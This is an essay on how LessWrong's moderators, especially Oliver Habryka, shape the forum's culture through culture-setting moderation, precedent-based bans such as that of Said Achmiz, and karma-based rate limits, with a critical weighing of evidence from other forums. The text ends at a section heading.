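# How LessWrong's moderators try to shape the culture of AI alignment discussion

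## LessWrong, its moderators and what they say the forum is for

LessWrong is a web forum for discussing human rationality and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009. Its members write long essays, called posts, and argue about them in the comments. Much of the public debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, takes place there. Its operators counted about 4.2 million visitors in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka, runs the forum.

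Lightcone also built the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research with a narrower set of contributors, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. (The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's message board, and the movement overlaps heavily with LessWrong's membership.) The two sites share a database and, according to the EA Forum's *What's changing with the new Forum*, do not keep their comments separate. Decisions about who may comment on LessWrong therefore also affect discussion of alignment research.

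### How the site works

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote several hundred blog posts on how to reason well, known as the Sequences. They are the closest thing LessWrong has to a textbook. LessWrong's *New User's Guide* (2023) compares them to calculus at a mathematics conference, where nobody tests attendees on it but people talk as if everyone knows it. One idea the guide gives as an example is "conservation of expected evidence", the rule that if seeing something would make you more confident of a belief, then failing to see it must make you less confident.

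Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users accumulate karma too, and votes from high-karma users count for more. In LessWrong's strategic overview of September 2017, Habryka described the first version of the formula, which set a vote's weight at the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. Someone with 25 karma could move a score by 2 points, and someone with 3,125 could move it by 5. He reasoned that people who regularly have real insights are better at spotting them in others. Weighted voting also means that members the community already likes have the most say in what it reads next. One early tester, commenting on LessWrong's launch announcement, complained that such karma measures how much people write more than how well.

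LessWrong's moderators have powers that ordinary voters lack. The 2017 plans gave them tools to cancel a user's votes, see who had voted on what, and move good posts to the front page. They can also impose a rate limit, which caps how often a user may post or comment, or a site-wide ban, which stops a user from posting, commenting or voting anywhere on LessWrong. Authors have a smaller power, called author moderation, which lets them delete comments on their own posts and bar users from commenting there. According to the launch announcement, LessWrong introduced it to make life easier for the best writers and to let different styles of moderation compete on one site.

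### Yudkowsky's garden

LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. AI was part of the motive from early on. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was frustrated with how people reasoned on his earlier mailing list and had made less progress in AI safety research than he wanted. He turned to teaching the thinking skills that the research needed, and hoped to return to the research once a community could continue the teaching without him.

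Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism" on 21 April 2009, when LessWrong was about two months old. The essay still heads the list of posts on the site's page about moderation, *Moderation (topic)*, which Ravid last updated in 2020.

Yudkowsky describes a process of selection in which good discussion attracts a bad commenter and its quality drops a little, or a lot if the newcomer is prolific or just articulate enough that the regulars feel they have to reply. Most old members stay because they have put years into the forum, but fewer good people join. Then a second bad commenter arrives and the two start talking to each other. Some of the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives elsewhere then leave, which makes the forum worse for everyone who might have joined.

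Yudkowsky thinks forums let poor comments drive good members away partly because educated people learn at university that censorship is a grave sin, and forget that universities keep most of the world out with fees, admissions and grades. He also blames an old egalitarian instinct against letting any one person become chief. If a forum has factions, he says, any attempt to defend it looks like a coup. Moderators doubt themselves far more than he would doubt them, and wait for a case so egregious that nobody could object, by which time the best members may have left. He asks ordinary readers to be bolder as well. If a comment seems poor and they hesitate to vote it down for fear of censoring someone, he bets that nine times out of ten it really is poor.

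Yudkowsky bases his claim that communities die of tolerance on his own experience of mailing lists and forums, and he doesn't count how many died of it and how many died of other causes. One LessWrong commenter later concluded from the decline of Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web, that communities die when they fail to teach newcomers their customs. The two explanations imply rather different remedies, though a moderator could try both.

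Yudkowsky argues that members are protected from a bad moderator because they can leave for another forum, and that a community whose moderators really are abusive is probably not worth saving. This is a reasonable answer when there are many forums, but it gets weaker the closer one forum comes to being the only place where a subject is discussed, because a critic who leaves it gives up most of the audience. The people who later revived LessWrong wanted it to become that kind of forum. Habryka's 2017 overview quotes at length a plea by Anna Salamon, a prominent member of the community, for a "single conversation" in which everybody has read the same essays and can build on them.

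### Decline and relaunch

LessWrong nearly died anyway. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013. Then the core writers drifted off, Yudkowsky to fiction and research and the essayist Scott Alexander to his own blog. By 2015, according to the EA Forum's summary, activity was a fraction of what it had been. The low point came in 2016 and 2017. By Habryka's account, one angry user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day and using them to vote down everyone he disliked. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's code, which gave moderators no way to stop this, and volunteers spent hours a day undoing votes by hand. Eventually the administrators switched off downvoting, which Yudkowsky had told readers in 2009 was their defence.

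People disagreed about what had gone wrong. A user called Alexandros, whom Habryka quotes in the 2017 overview, blamed a lack of ownership, saying that nobody knew who was in charge and that Yudkowsky had left without admitting that his experiment with well-kept gardens had failed. Alexander gave eight causes, including a flood of posts that embarrassed the better writers and a norm against politics that nobody enforced very well. Habryka mostly agreed with Alexandros. He wrote that the right question was why the site should have succeeded at all when nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources to fix anything.

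The moderators got their mandate informally. Someone proposed Matthew Graves, a long-standing user who posts as Vaniver, others agreed, and he became "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title from open-source software. On a New Year's Eve walk, Habryka, who had just left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Graves he might like to revive LessWrong. Graves had no plans for the site and said yes. Habryka taught himself to program well enough to write a new site, and with Ben Pace and others opened it for public testing in September 2017 as LessWrong 2.0. The team promised a vote among users with at least a thousand karma on whether to adopt the new design, and called a vote on the move in March 2018. That vote was about the site, and nobody elected the moderators. Habryka's authority comes from Graves's agreement and the years of work Habryka then put in.

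In 2021 the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure, since it was by then doing a good deal besides LessWrong. It has since left the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a teaching organisation that used to be its legal home, for a separate nonprofit under Habryka, as Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising page on Manifund sets out. LessWrong's team page had not caught up with that change in June 2026, but it remains the best guide to who does what:

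| Person | Role on the team page, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Project lead |
| Ruben Bloom ("Ruby") | Core team |
| Robert Mushkatblat | Core team, technical leadership |
| Raymond Arnold ("Raemon") | Core team |
| Elizabeth V | Moderator |
| Matthew Graves ("Vaniver") | Administrator, still with the "dictator" title |

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which owns LessWrong's web address, but he no longer helps run the site. The table understates how senior Bloom has been. He took over daily management around 2021, signed the 2023 guide as lead administrator and moderator, and is still listed as LessWrong's team lead on his EA Forum profile. Bloom also said that in 2023 three people made decisions, working closely together and checking with each other before any large one. Habryka has since become directly involved again, and he himself announced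 the 2025 ban of Said Achmiz, a long-standing critic.

### Rules and culture

LessWrong's moderators step in when someone breaks a rule, such as one against spam, threats or insults. They also practise what can be called culture-setting moderation, which aims for a chosen style and standard of discussion whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

A newcomer might write, politely and sincerely, that dangerous AI is nothing to worry about because people could always unplug it. The comment is on topic, and a moderator acting only as a referee would have no reason to intervene. But LessWrong's members have spent hundreds of hours on that argument, and the newcomer shows no sign of having read any of the replies. Regulars must either repeat themselves or leave the point unanswered for the next visitor to see. A culture-setting moderator may hold the comment back and refer the newcomer to the earlier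 debate, out of concern for the combined effect of a hundred such comments, each of which does little harm alone.

This was the plan from the beginning. Habryka wrote in 2017 that he wanted moderation that "goes far beyond dealing with trolls" and makes good habits of reasoning part of the whole site. He said one of the old forum's failures was its inability to act when people turned out to be cranks or "just unable to productively engage with the material", though people in the second group break no rule. The launch announcement ranked an effective culture far above any software feature, and Bloom's guide says that what makes the community special will not last without deliberate effort. Bloom borrows Yudkowsky's phrase "well-kept garden" to describe what the team looks after.

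In 2017, Habryka compared newcomers to undergraduates, who say naive things about their field and need somebody to explain why the ideas are bad. He thought this phase was essential to learning anything difficult. He estimated from interviews with leading commenters that people took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often. He wanted to let beginners write where few people would see their posts, and to promote the good ones. This was a more patient approach than the tighter filtering that the team introduced from 2023.

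### What Habryka wants to protect

Habryka gave a fuller account of what the forum is for in February 2023, on *The Filan Cabinet*, a podcast by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan. He named two purposes, rationality and existential risk (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future), and put existential risk first. Yudkowsky had once imagined a project of some fifty years to make people saner. Habryka said there was no longer time for that because powerful AI might arrive too soon, so people on LessWrong now learn to reason well largely to survive it. He partly regretted this change. A reader of Bloom's guide made a related complaint, that the guide says the site is about rationality but a newcomer will find mostly AI.

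He thinks good discussion has to be protected from reputation management. His main example was hospitals, where he said the staff will protect one another if someone tries to find out which doctors get better results. In his account, the people at the top of a profession have little to gain from a new measurement and a lot to lose, so their colleagues become uneasy about the question a medical institution ought to care about most. He cited no study for this, and the example is more useful as an illustration of his worry than as evidence about medicine. Elsewhere he has called this worry the "LinkedIn attractor" and paired it with an opposite one, the "sneer attractor".

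Habryka contrasted this with a memory from 2014, when he was a teenager reading a comment thread about why some services keep getting more expensive. One person proposed an explanation, another brought evidence against it, and after some back and forth the first admitted to being wrong. Habryka wrote to a friend in capital letters that he had just seen someone change their mind on the internet. But he said the site as a whole "sucks" on a cosmic scale as a way of training people to think, and is only a bit better than most of what exists.

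Two of his design choices follow from this. First, he refused to hide usernames for the first day after a comment appears, which people had often suggested so that readers would judge the words alone. He argued that on LessWrong the person objecting to your post may have written something you have relied on for years, and the name tells you whether replying is likely to be productive. A supporter of blind review would say that this protects established reputations, an objection he did not address. Second, he made the site's upkeep visible. Writers had told him they held back because they expected the site to decline, so he promised the core contributors that he would keep it healthy for five years. He compared the steady stream of improvements to a clean house, which shows people that somebody is looking after it.

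He said less about moderation itself, and some of what he did say is hard to reconcile with the garden essay. He said people have to be chosen more carefully for an office than for a website, because a single bad commenter can be annoying but not *that* annoying, whereas a bad colleague can ruin an organisation. He also said he would like to be able to tell someone that their last three mistakes all lean the same way and that they do not seem to be trying to find the truth, but he cannot. On the internet, he said, people nearly always hear this as "You're an idiot."

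Habryka later argued that anyone with something to gain will try to capture a body that has the power to declare who is trustworthy. His example was a board that CFAR had set up to settle disputes in the Berkeley community. By his account, a man he considered abusive won over its members almost at once, and they backed him against the people who complained. He thought HR departments go wrong in the same way. He did not say whether he thought this applied to forum moderators.

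## The argument that moderators should shape a forum's culture

Habryka's case for culture-setting moderation rests on four claims. Forums drift into bad habits if nobody tends them. Fixed rules can't prevent this, because much of the harm comes from comments that break no rule. Moderators therefore have to judge how someone's comments affect the discussion, which takes taste. Finally, one person should make the hard decisions and answer for them. Habryka set out most of this in his August 2025 ban announcement, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, and some of it in an April 2024 statement of principles, after users complained about rate limits. Someone could accept some of these claims without the others, for instance by agreeing that forums drift but wanting a court to make the hard decisions.

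### Two ways for a forum to go bad

An attractor is a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. Habryka thinks online communities have two bad attractors.

In the sneer attractor, people tear things down with vague contempt. Habryka's examples include 4chan and SneerClub, a forum for mocking LessWrong and its circle. A good sneer, he says, never states what is wrong. One reader assumes the target is dishonest and another assumes he is stupid, so they seem to agree even though they share no view. If anyone asks what the objection is, people answer with irony. He adds that people who sneer together aren't trading or building anything together, so they have no need to develop ways of talking that get results.

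In the LinkedIn attractor, nobody says anything bad about a fellow member. Members gain little if people think badly of one another, and they gain if they praise each other, so these bargains spread until the group protects everyone's reputation, as in Habryka's story about hospitals. This hurts outsiders who want to know whom to trust. They are scattered and have no part in the bargains, but they can sometimes push back. Habryka gives the example of Uber, which lets passengers rate drivers, whereas the old taxi cartels made it nearly impossible to pool complaints.

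A community can have both problems at once, praising its members and sneering at everyone else. Reducing one can also worsen the other. A commenter who attacks weak posts discourages undeserved praise but may teach everyone else to sneer, and Habryka thinks Achmiz had both effects. He fears that fewer people would risk posting new ideas and fewer would visit to look for them, until little was left but complaints about the surrounding scene. He doesn't expect LessWrong to become as bad as SneerClub. All this is his impression of how the internet works, which he supports with examples but no measurements.

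### Evidence from other forums

Elitist Jerks, a forum about the video game *World of Warcraft*, is a useful test of Yudkowsky's advice because its moderators enforced strict standards for six years. Members worked out detailed mathematical models of the game. One moderator described the results on LessWrong, in a reply to "Well-Kept Gardens". Members had almost stopped discussing anything they couldn't quantify, even in threads set aside for it. The forum depended on a few dozen people who maintained the models. Members couldn't question a model's output without detailed proof of a bug, so readers trusted the weak models as much as the strong ones. The moderators were wondering whether this was the community they had meant to create.

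The moderators also issued public reprimands, often sarcastic, and defended harsh language as a way to filter members. So a forum can be carefully moderated and still become narrow, and some of the sneering can come from its moderators.

In *Discourse Norms*, an essay posted on LessWrong, Davis Kingsley argued that the old LessWrong died because it had the wrong standards. In Kingsley's account, Yudkowsky had watched low-quality chat ruin a mailing list called SL4 and learned to guard against it, but LessWrong's problem was nitpicking. The strongest contributors disliked it and left, those who stayed had less to offer, and the site's reputation fell, which drove more people away. Kingsley also worried that moderators would protect their friends against an unpopular newcomer. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's problem arises when your group of friends is being diluted, and Kingsley's when you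 are trying to dilute it. Kingsley partly agrees with Habryka, since both think carping critics drive good writers away. But Kingsley's diagnosis implies that "moderate more" is poor advice for a forum whose standards are already wrong.

There is better evidence that moderators can change behaviour at all. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, Matias and the moderators put a notice at the top of some of 2,190 discussions and left it off the rest. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the notice, so that it couldn't affect what they removed. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical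 advice and anything off-topic, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators.

Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. With it, the chance rose by about 8 percentage points, and the number of newcomers' comments rose by 70% on average. Together, these averages imply that the notice roughly doubled the number of acceptable comments from newcomers, but also gave moderators something like 40% more bad ones to remove. Matias warned that total removals may have gone up. He also couldn't tell whether people behaved better or different people chose to comment, though either would serve a forum that wants a certain culture.

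Unenforced reminders have worked less well. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities to discuss politics for four weeks. In two of the communities they reminded people to stay civil but did not remove or penalise uncivil comments, and they found no effect on toxicity. However, there was little toxicity to reduce, and only two communities received the reminders. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using an imitation newsfeed, and none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. On r/science, by contrast, moderators were deleting about half of all newcomers' comments. Perhaps stated norms work when people can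 see that somebody enforces them, though none of these experiments compared enforced rules with unenforced ones.

Oswald and colleagues also found that people who saw the discussions as toxic and disrespectful were more likely to post nothing. Among people who did post, those who saw the discussions as toxic posted more. This fits the idea of drift, because a hostile forum could come to be dominated by the people who mind hostility least.

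I would be wary of taking any of this as evidence about LessWrong. Almost anyone can recognise a joke or medical advice, but Habryka is worried about polite questions that convey contempt, which are harder to recognise. The software that Oswald and colleagues used to rate toxicity would probably give most of them low scores. None of the experiments measured whether anyone's ideas improved.

### Harm that breaks no rule

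Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's moderators, explained the trouble with judging comments one at a time. In his example, bad behaviour is rated from 0 to 10 and moderators act at 3. One comment at 2.9 isn't worth their time, but hundreds from the same person can gradually damage a forum. When a moderator finally acts, it looks like an overreaction because onlookers see only the latest comment.

Habryka's main example is the polite question that implies a criticism. In a mathematics seminar, someone might ask how the speaker got from one step to the next, and mean that the step is wrong. People in the room can hear the tone, and if someone keeps asking questions with easy answers, the others eventually ask him to interrupt less. On a forum, readers can't hear tone, they come and go, and few follow enough threads to notice that someone keeps asking such questions. Habryka guesses that an author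 needs about five times as long to answer a critical comment acceptably as the critic needed to write it. If that is even roughly right, a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, regardless of how good the work is.

Habryka argued in 2024 against relying on rules to prevent this, because people press right up against every bright line a moderator draws. He granted that people benefit from knowing in advance what will get them removed, but he did not think a forum could work like a modern court. Arnold similarly argued that the rules suit people who want to fit in and occasionally have a bad day, but do much less to stop someone who obeys them all while working hard to turn LessWrong into a different kind of site.

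So the moderators rely on precedents. They decide a case, explain why, and use the explanation as a guide to later ones. Habryka drew three guidelines from the Achmiz case:

- Commenters are partly responsible for what others read between the lines, especially if many readers keep drawing the same implication and the supposed misreading helps the commenter in disputes.
- People shouldn't try to win arguments by outlasting everyone else.
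- Someone who builds things that help LessWrong's mission gets more tolerance.

He also says that moderators must be able to police the "vibe" of someone's comments without always explaining which words produce it.

Users can't easily tell from this what will get them punished. In a 2025 exchange with Habryka, Zack M. Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer and a friend of Achmiz, objected to moderation of "social punishment", meaning comments that try to make others think less of someone. He said that if users can't tell where the moderators draw that line, they will hold back honest negative opinions that the site needs. Habryka replied that he had never proposed to forbid all such comments, and that persistent, obnoxious commenters had scared off far more speech than any policy of his. He may be right, but that doesn't help a careful user work out what is allowed. Habryka has, however, started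 redesigning the moderation page so that people can find past decisions, and he gives frank private feedback to anyone who asks where they stand.

The comparison with case law also makes the system look a little better than it is. In a court, precedents constrain the judge, and a losing party can often appeal. Habryka treats his precedents as guidelines and says his views of what works on LessWrong change with new evidence. Specific rules had also been of some use. Arnold recalled that Achmiz refused to change his general style but offered to stop commenting in particular ways if the moderators gave him specific rules. They did, and Arnold said this "sorta worked for awhile", though he wasn't satisfied with the result.

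Habryka borrows an argument from the economics of crime to say how harsh penalties should be. If an offence is worth G to the offender, and moderators catch him with probability p, a penalty deters him only if it is larger than G/p. If they catch one offence in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. He concludes that veiled aggression needs a heavier punishment than open aggression, because it is harder to catch. I think this leaves out the important fact that moderators sometimes punish innocent people. Veiled aggression is hard to catch because it looks like honest curiosity, so the heaviest penalties would fall in the cases where a moderator is most likely to be wrong.

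### Effects, effort and taste

When a user protested in 2024 that nearly all the people under rate limits were sincerely trying, Habryka said he paid little attention to effort. He looks at how someone's comments affect the discussion. If anything, he said, effort counts against a person, because someone who contributes well without trying might do even better with some motivation. He will also restrict comments that do no active harm, because they make the good ones harder to find.

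Teaching people would be kinder, but Habryka says he has spent many hundreds of hours giving individual feedback and that it seldom helps much, particularly the second or third time. He says teenagers and people still learning English are exceptions. The stricter approach is hard on sincere people, but a confused comment takes up the same amount of its readers' time whatever the writer intended.

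Somebody has to decide which effects are good. In 2025 Habryka wrote that a place like LessWrong needs a culture "driven by someone with taste", who trusts their own judgement and doesn't expect consensus. He said that winning arguments in the comments would not be enough, because he would have to persuade every person who was doing harm. He also thinks that any forum excludes 99% of possible positions, so it can't make a priority of worrying about each perspective it might lose. Davis answered that healthy cultures grow out of interactions among many different members, and that people can share a website without sharing the same taste. Habryka replied that he had never asked everyone to share his taste, and that people routinely spend time in places run by someone whose taste differs from theirs.

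Davis's larger objection is that the standard is whatever the moderators like. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Davis (2026) complained that the principles in the ban announcement either contradict the decision or come down to value "by the lights of the moderators", a phrase from Habryka's guideline about people who comment a lot and add little. He has also argued that a moderator who worries about people leaving will tend to side with whoever is popular over whoever is right.

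Habryka replies that he has argued for his principles at length and that most of the site's core stakeholders broadly accept them. Matthew Graves, one of the moderators, has said that some stakeholders could make Habryka's job impossible by turning against him. Achmiz found these references to stakeholders suspiciously vague, and I can see why, since neither Habryka nor Graves listed the stakeholders or said how many held which views. Habryka has probably read more LessWrong comments than almost anybody, which is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but he has no independent measure of the effects he is judging.

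The extra tolerance for builders also fits somewhat poorly with judging comments by their effects, since a person's comments are just as tiring to answer if they have built a useful website. Habryka defends the policy by looking at the whole community, where someone who is difficult in one place may be valuable in another. That is reasonable to consider, but it means moderators can treat two people differently for equally damaging comments.

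### One person instead of a court

Habryka considered a court for the most serious cases. The head moderator would appoint impartial judges, who would have secure terms and independence. He decided against it, partly because the work is difficult and good judges would be expensive. He also expects panels to do a poor job because their members seldom lose anything if the result is bad, whereas his own salary and reputation depend on LessWrong.

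Habryka also suspects that organisations like committees because their decisions are harder to attack. He doesn't want LessWrong to have what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "blankfaces", officials who hide behind procedure. He wants unhappy users to be able to talk to the person responsible, who could change his mind during the conversation. His story about the CFAR dispute board, which he says an abuser won over, is also an argument against committees. However, an abuser who can win over a panel might also win over one person, and a panel has other members who might notice.

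Habryka tries to keep some of the advantages of a court. He encourages colleagues who disagree with a decision to publish their reasons. He promises to step away from the argument for at least a few days before banning anyone with a substantial history on the site. The person affected should nearly always be able to publish a defence on LessWrong, and the moderators should help people find it.

These habits are useful, but they depend heavily on Habryka. The colleagues he invites to disagree work for an organisation he runs, and he acknowledges that people might otherwise support him out of fear of retaliation. On open debate, Davis points out that when a user posted a question about the Achmiz ban, Habryka unlisted it and moved it to the comments under his own announcement. Habryka said he wanted to avoid several separate posts discussing the same case without the context.

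Someone could remove Habryka by persuading Yudkowsky to make another person head moderator, or by persuading the board of Lightcone Infrastructure to replace him as chief executive. Habryka admits that the process is less clear than he would like. Graves sits on that board, but Habryka also consults him before decisions like the Achmiz ban. This makes Graves an odd check on Habryka, since he would be reviewing decisions he had helped to make. But Graves may also have restrained those decisions. He suspects that Achmiz would have been banned several years earlier if he had left the moderation team at the start of LessWrong 2.0.

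### The freedom to leave

Habryka says he is comfortable with so few checks mainly because anyone can stop using LessWrong. There are plenty of other places to read and argue, and he thinks leaving probably isn't a big deal for most people. He asks anyone who leaves to say so publicly, so that he and others can see how much support the site has.

Davis thinks this contradicts the reason for reviving LessWrong. In 2017 Habryka endorsed Anna Salamon's plea for a single conversation, which was meant to bring a scattered community back together. Davis says you can't call a community together and then tell part of it to go elsewhere. He would accept either "our website, our rules" or the idea that Habryka looks after an inherited institution as a coherent position. He objects to switching between them by treating LessWrong as the community's common meeting place when seeking support and as just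 another website when someone complains.

He also describes users as trapped, because one person leaving changes nothing and moving everyone at once is very hard to organise. Habryka concedes part of this in the same post where he tells people they can leave. When he explains why builders get more tolerance, he says that a ban from LessWrong affects someone's ability to take part in the wider rationality community. If so, people who choose to leave would also find it harder to take part.

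Graves answers that LessWrong contains two cultures with different aims, and that they should "shake hands and have different websites". Otherwise, he says, they will fight forever, like two control systems trying to set the same variable to different values. Davis replied that people on either side might want to read the other, and that space on a website isn't scarce. He accepts some moderation, and notes that established users don't complain when moderators reject poor posts from newcomers. But he thinks authors can ban a critic they dislike from their own posts, and that a majority's mild annoyance shouldn't outweigh a minority's strong wish to stay.

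It isn't clear where people who prefer the other culture would go. Graves suggested that those who preferred Achmiz's vision might follow him to Data Secrets Lox, a forum with some of the same sort of members. Achmiz said he would be delighted to see them there, but that it is a general-interest forum and isn't trying to do what LessWrong does. Davis still posts on LessWrong, and he advises other critics to do the same but to keep the main copy of their writing on a blog they control. He admits that he can't honestly say it would have been better if LessWrong 2.0 had never existed.

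## Filtering newcomers and limiting how often users may post

In spring 2023 LessWrong's moderators had to apply these ideas to an influx of new users. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and at the end of March Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, which led many readers to the forum. On 4 April, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Raymond Arnold wrote that the new arrivals seemed to care more about discussing AI than about any standard of discussion, and that everyone should expect heavier moderation. Within days, moderators had to approve a new user's comments before other people could see them, and users needed somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote.

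Arnold compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as professors but doesn't admit everyone who applies, so a first post was a kind of admissions essay. He advised newcomers to state their main point in about three sentences and to save fiction and long manifestos for later, because moderators had many submissions to judge each day. The comparison is a little generous to LessWrong, because universities publish their entry requirements, while Arnold conceded that newcomers had no easy way to look up "the basics" he expected of them.

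Arnold set the highest bar for posts about AI because so many came in. He wanted authors to already know the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. If the team rejected an AI post, he recommended that its author spend about 16 hours on background reading and then about 4 hours thinking about one question they couldn't yet answer. He was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

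He also drafted notes on proposals and objections that the team had seen too often:

- Some people suggest building an AI that does nothing. Arnold called this a very expensive rock, since other people will still build AIs that do things.
- Some suggest telling the AI, in a plain English sentence, to do something good. He replied that nobody knew how to point an AI at a goal, and that the sentence hides a great many assumptions.
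- Some call the whole concern a doomsday cult. He thought this a reasonable first reaction to the *TIME* article, but the site had heard it many times, and a critic needed to address the actual arguments.

The second of these shows the risk of treating a question as closed. Arnold noted at the time that Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, expected ordinary training methods to produce AIs that could carry out moderately complicated instructions. Xu was right, although that doesn't settle whether such systems are safe. Arnold was also strict with pessimists. He didn't strongly disagree with the many posts claiming that alignment was doomed, but he found most of them poorly argued.

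### How rate limits work

The team uses rate limits because checking a user's first comment does little to stop them from writing many poor ones later. In the discussion under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, Arnold first proposed that every new user start with one comment a day and one post a week. The version he announced that June, in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, was milder for beginners and became stricter as a user received more downvotes.

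The software looks at a user's lifetime karma and at "recent karma", the net score of the last 20 posts and comments without the user's own votes. It also counts how many different people have voted the user down, so that one angry reader can't trigger the stronger limits alone. Arnold's list of January 2025 gives these limits on comments:

| Trigger | Comments allowed |
|---|---|
| Lifetime karma below 5 | 3 a day |
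| Lifetime karma below 0 | 1 a day |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, lifetime karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters, lifetime karma 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
| Karma on the past month's writing −30 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, lifetime karma below 0 | 1 a week |

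Similar limits on posts run from two a week for beginners to one every four weeks.

Suppose a newcomer writes ten comments that earn one point each, which is enough to escape the beginner's limit. In an eleventh comment, the newcomer calls worry about AI a doomsday cult, and four readers vote it down to −17. The newcomer's lifetime karma is now −7, which limits them to one comment a day. The next day they post an angry defence, and readers vote it down to −9. Their lifetime karma falls to −16, and the limit tightens to one comment every three days.

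If the newcomer then calms down and every later comment earns 2 points, the first one brings the total to −14 and allows one comment a day again. Seven more daily comments bring it to zero, and three comments on the following day lift the last restriction. The whole episode takes about eleven days. If nobody votes on the later comments, the newcomer has to write 19 of them, over almost two months, to push the doomsday-cult remark out of the last 20 items. Even then, lifetime karma is still negative, so the limit of one comment a day remains.

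Arnold compared the limit for negative karma to getting caught in a spam filter, which is sometimes unfair but does little harm. His page is less clear about established users. He wrote in a later note that the escalating limits now apply only to people with negative karma, but several entries in his list don't include that condition.

Moderators can also impose limits by hand, for as long as they choose. In one case they allowed a user one comment and one post a week and promised to review the limit after three months. Habryka prefers limits to bans because the person can still complain about the decision and, in most cases, comment freely on their own posts. He said a limit of one comment every three days should be read as a request to comment mainly on their own posts. Ruben Bloom thought bans felt so serious that the team had used them too little, but he worried that some rate limits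 were "80% of a ban without feeling to us moderators like that".

The protection against a single angry voter turned out to be weak. One user complained that an opponent's strong downvotes on a few replies had been enough to restrict him. A moderator agreed that there was a flaw. People who comment a lot collect several downvoters even when most readers like their work, so one more strong vote can push them over a threshold. The same user advised anyone under a limit to write comments that nobody would vote on, because these push the unpopular ones out of the last 20. This was sensible under the rules but presumably the opposite of what the team wanted. He later reported that complaining had got his limit removed.

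### The trial of spring 2024

By April 2024 the team was testing another way to find users whose commenting it might limit. The software flagged anyone with about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that already had a negative score. Habryka and another moderator, kave, then reviewed each case and limited about 60% of the people flagged.

In kave's view, the rule did not have "an amazing track record so far". Human review mattered, since moderators cleared two in five of those flagged. We don't know how often they were right about the rest, because nobody outside the team checked their decisions.

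The moderators also communicated the limits poorly. When the software limits someone automatically, it shows a message explaining why. People whom moderators limited by hand saw no such message when they tried to comment, and kave accepted that the team probably should have built one. Habryka thinks moderators owe explanations to long-standing users but mostly not to new ones, who have invested little in the site. He admitted that in this round the moderators hadn't given established users enough chance to argue back.

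### Judging how people reason

Habryka says he judges how people reach their conclusions and tries to ignore whether he agrees. He believes he holds himself to a higher standard before restricting someone who disagrees with him. He sees his mandate as covering only the site's shared way of reasoning. He has asked users to complain if they see moderators punish an opinion that someone reached by sensible means.

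One commenter on Arnold's 2023 announcement gave the example of a newcomer who argues that general intelligence can't exist because of the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other. The usual reply is that the real world, unlike the set of all possible problems, has patterns, and that humans exploit them well enough to do physics and run hospitals, so a machine might too. Moderators would probably reject a post that shows no knowledge of this reply and send the newcomer a link. A post that reaches the same conclusion but answers the reply, perhaps by arguing that the problems we care about have too little in common for one system to master, should be accepted. Progress in AI since 2023 has made that case harder to argue, but commenters can raise that without moderators rejecting the post.

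It's harder to say how the moderators should treat a machine learning expert who has never read LessWrong. They consider knowledge of the site's earlier debates part of reasoning well, and in a draft FAQ for rejected authors they estimate the core readings at over half a million words. In 2023, Arnold asked which philosophical foundations the site could take for granted and gave reductionism as an example. But reductionism is itself a conclusion, and many careful philosophers reject it, so the moderators can't separate method from conclusion quite as cleanly as Habryka suggests.

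A sceptic who argues well ought to do well on LessWrong. Arnold pointed out that Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was for a long time the site's most upvoted post, and that Paul Christiano's long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky was also very popular. These are good examples of the site rewarding criticism, but fairly easy ones, because both men were already well known and Christiano takes the danger from AI very seriously.

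In Arnold's experience, readers usually give a few karma points to a poor comment that agrees with the consensus and take a few from a poor comment that disagrees. He thought it fair to question this, though he broadly trusted the karma system. When karma controls how often people may post, a mediocre sceptic keeps running into limits that an equally mediocre believer never meets, though an excellent sceptic can still thrive.

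### The charge of gatekeeping

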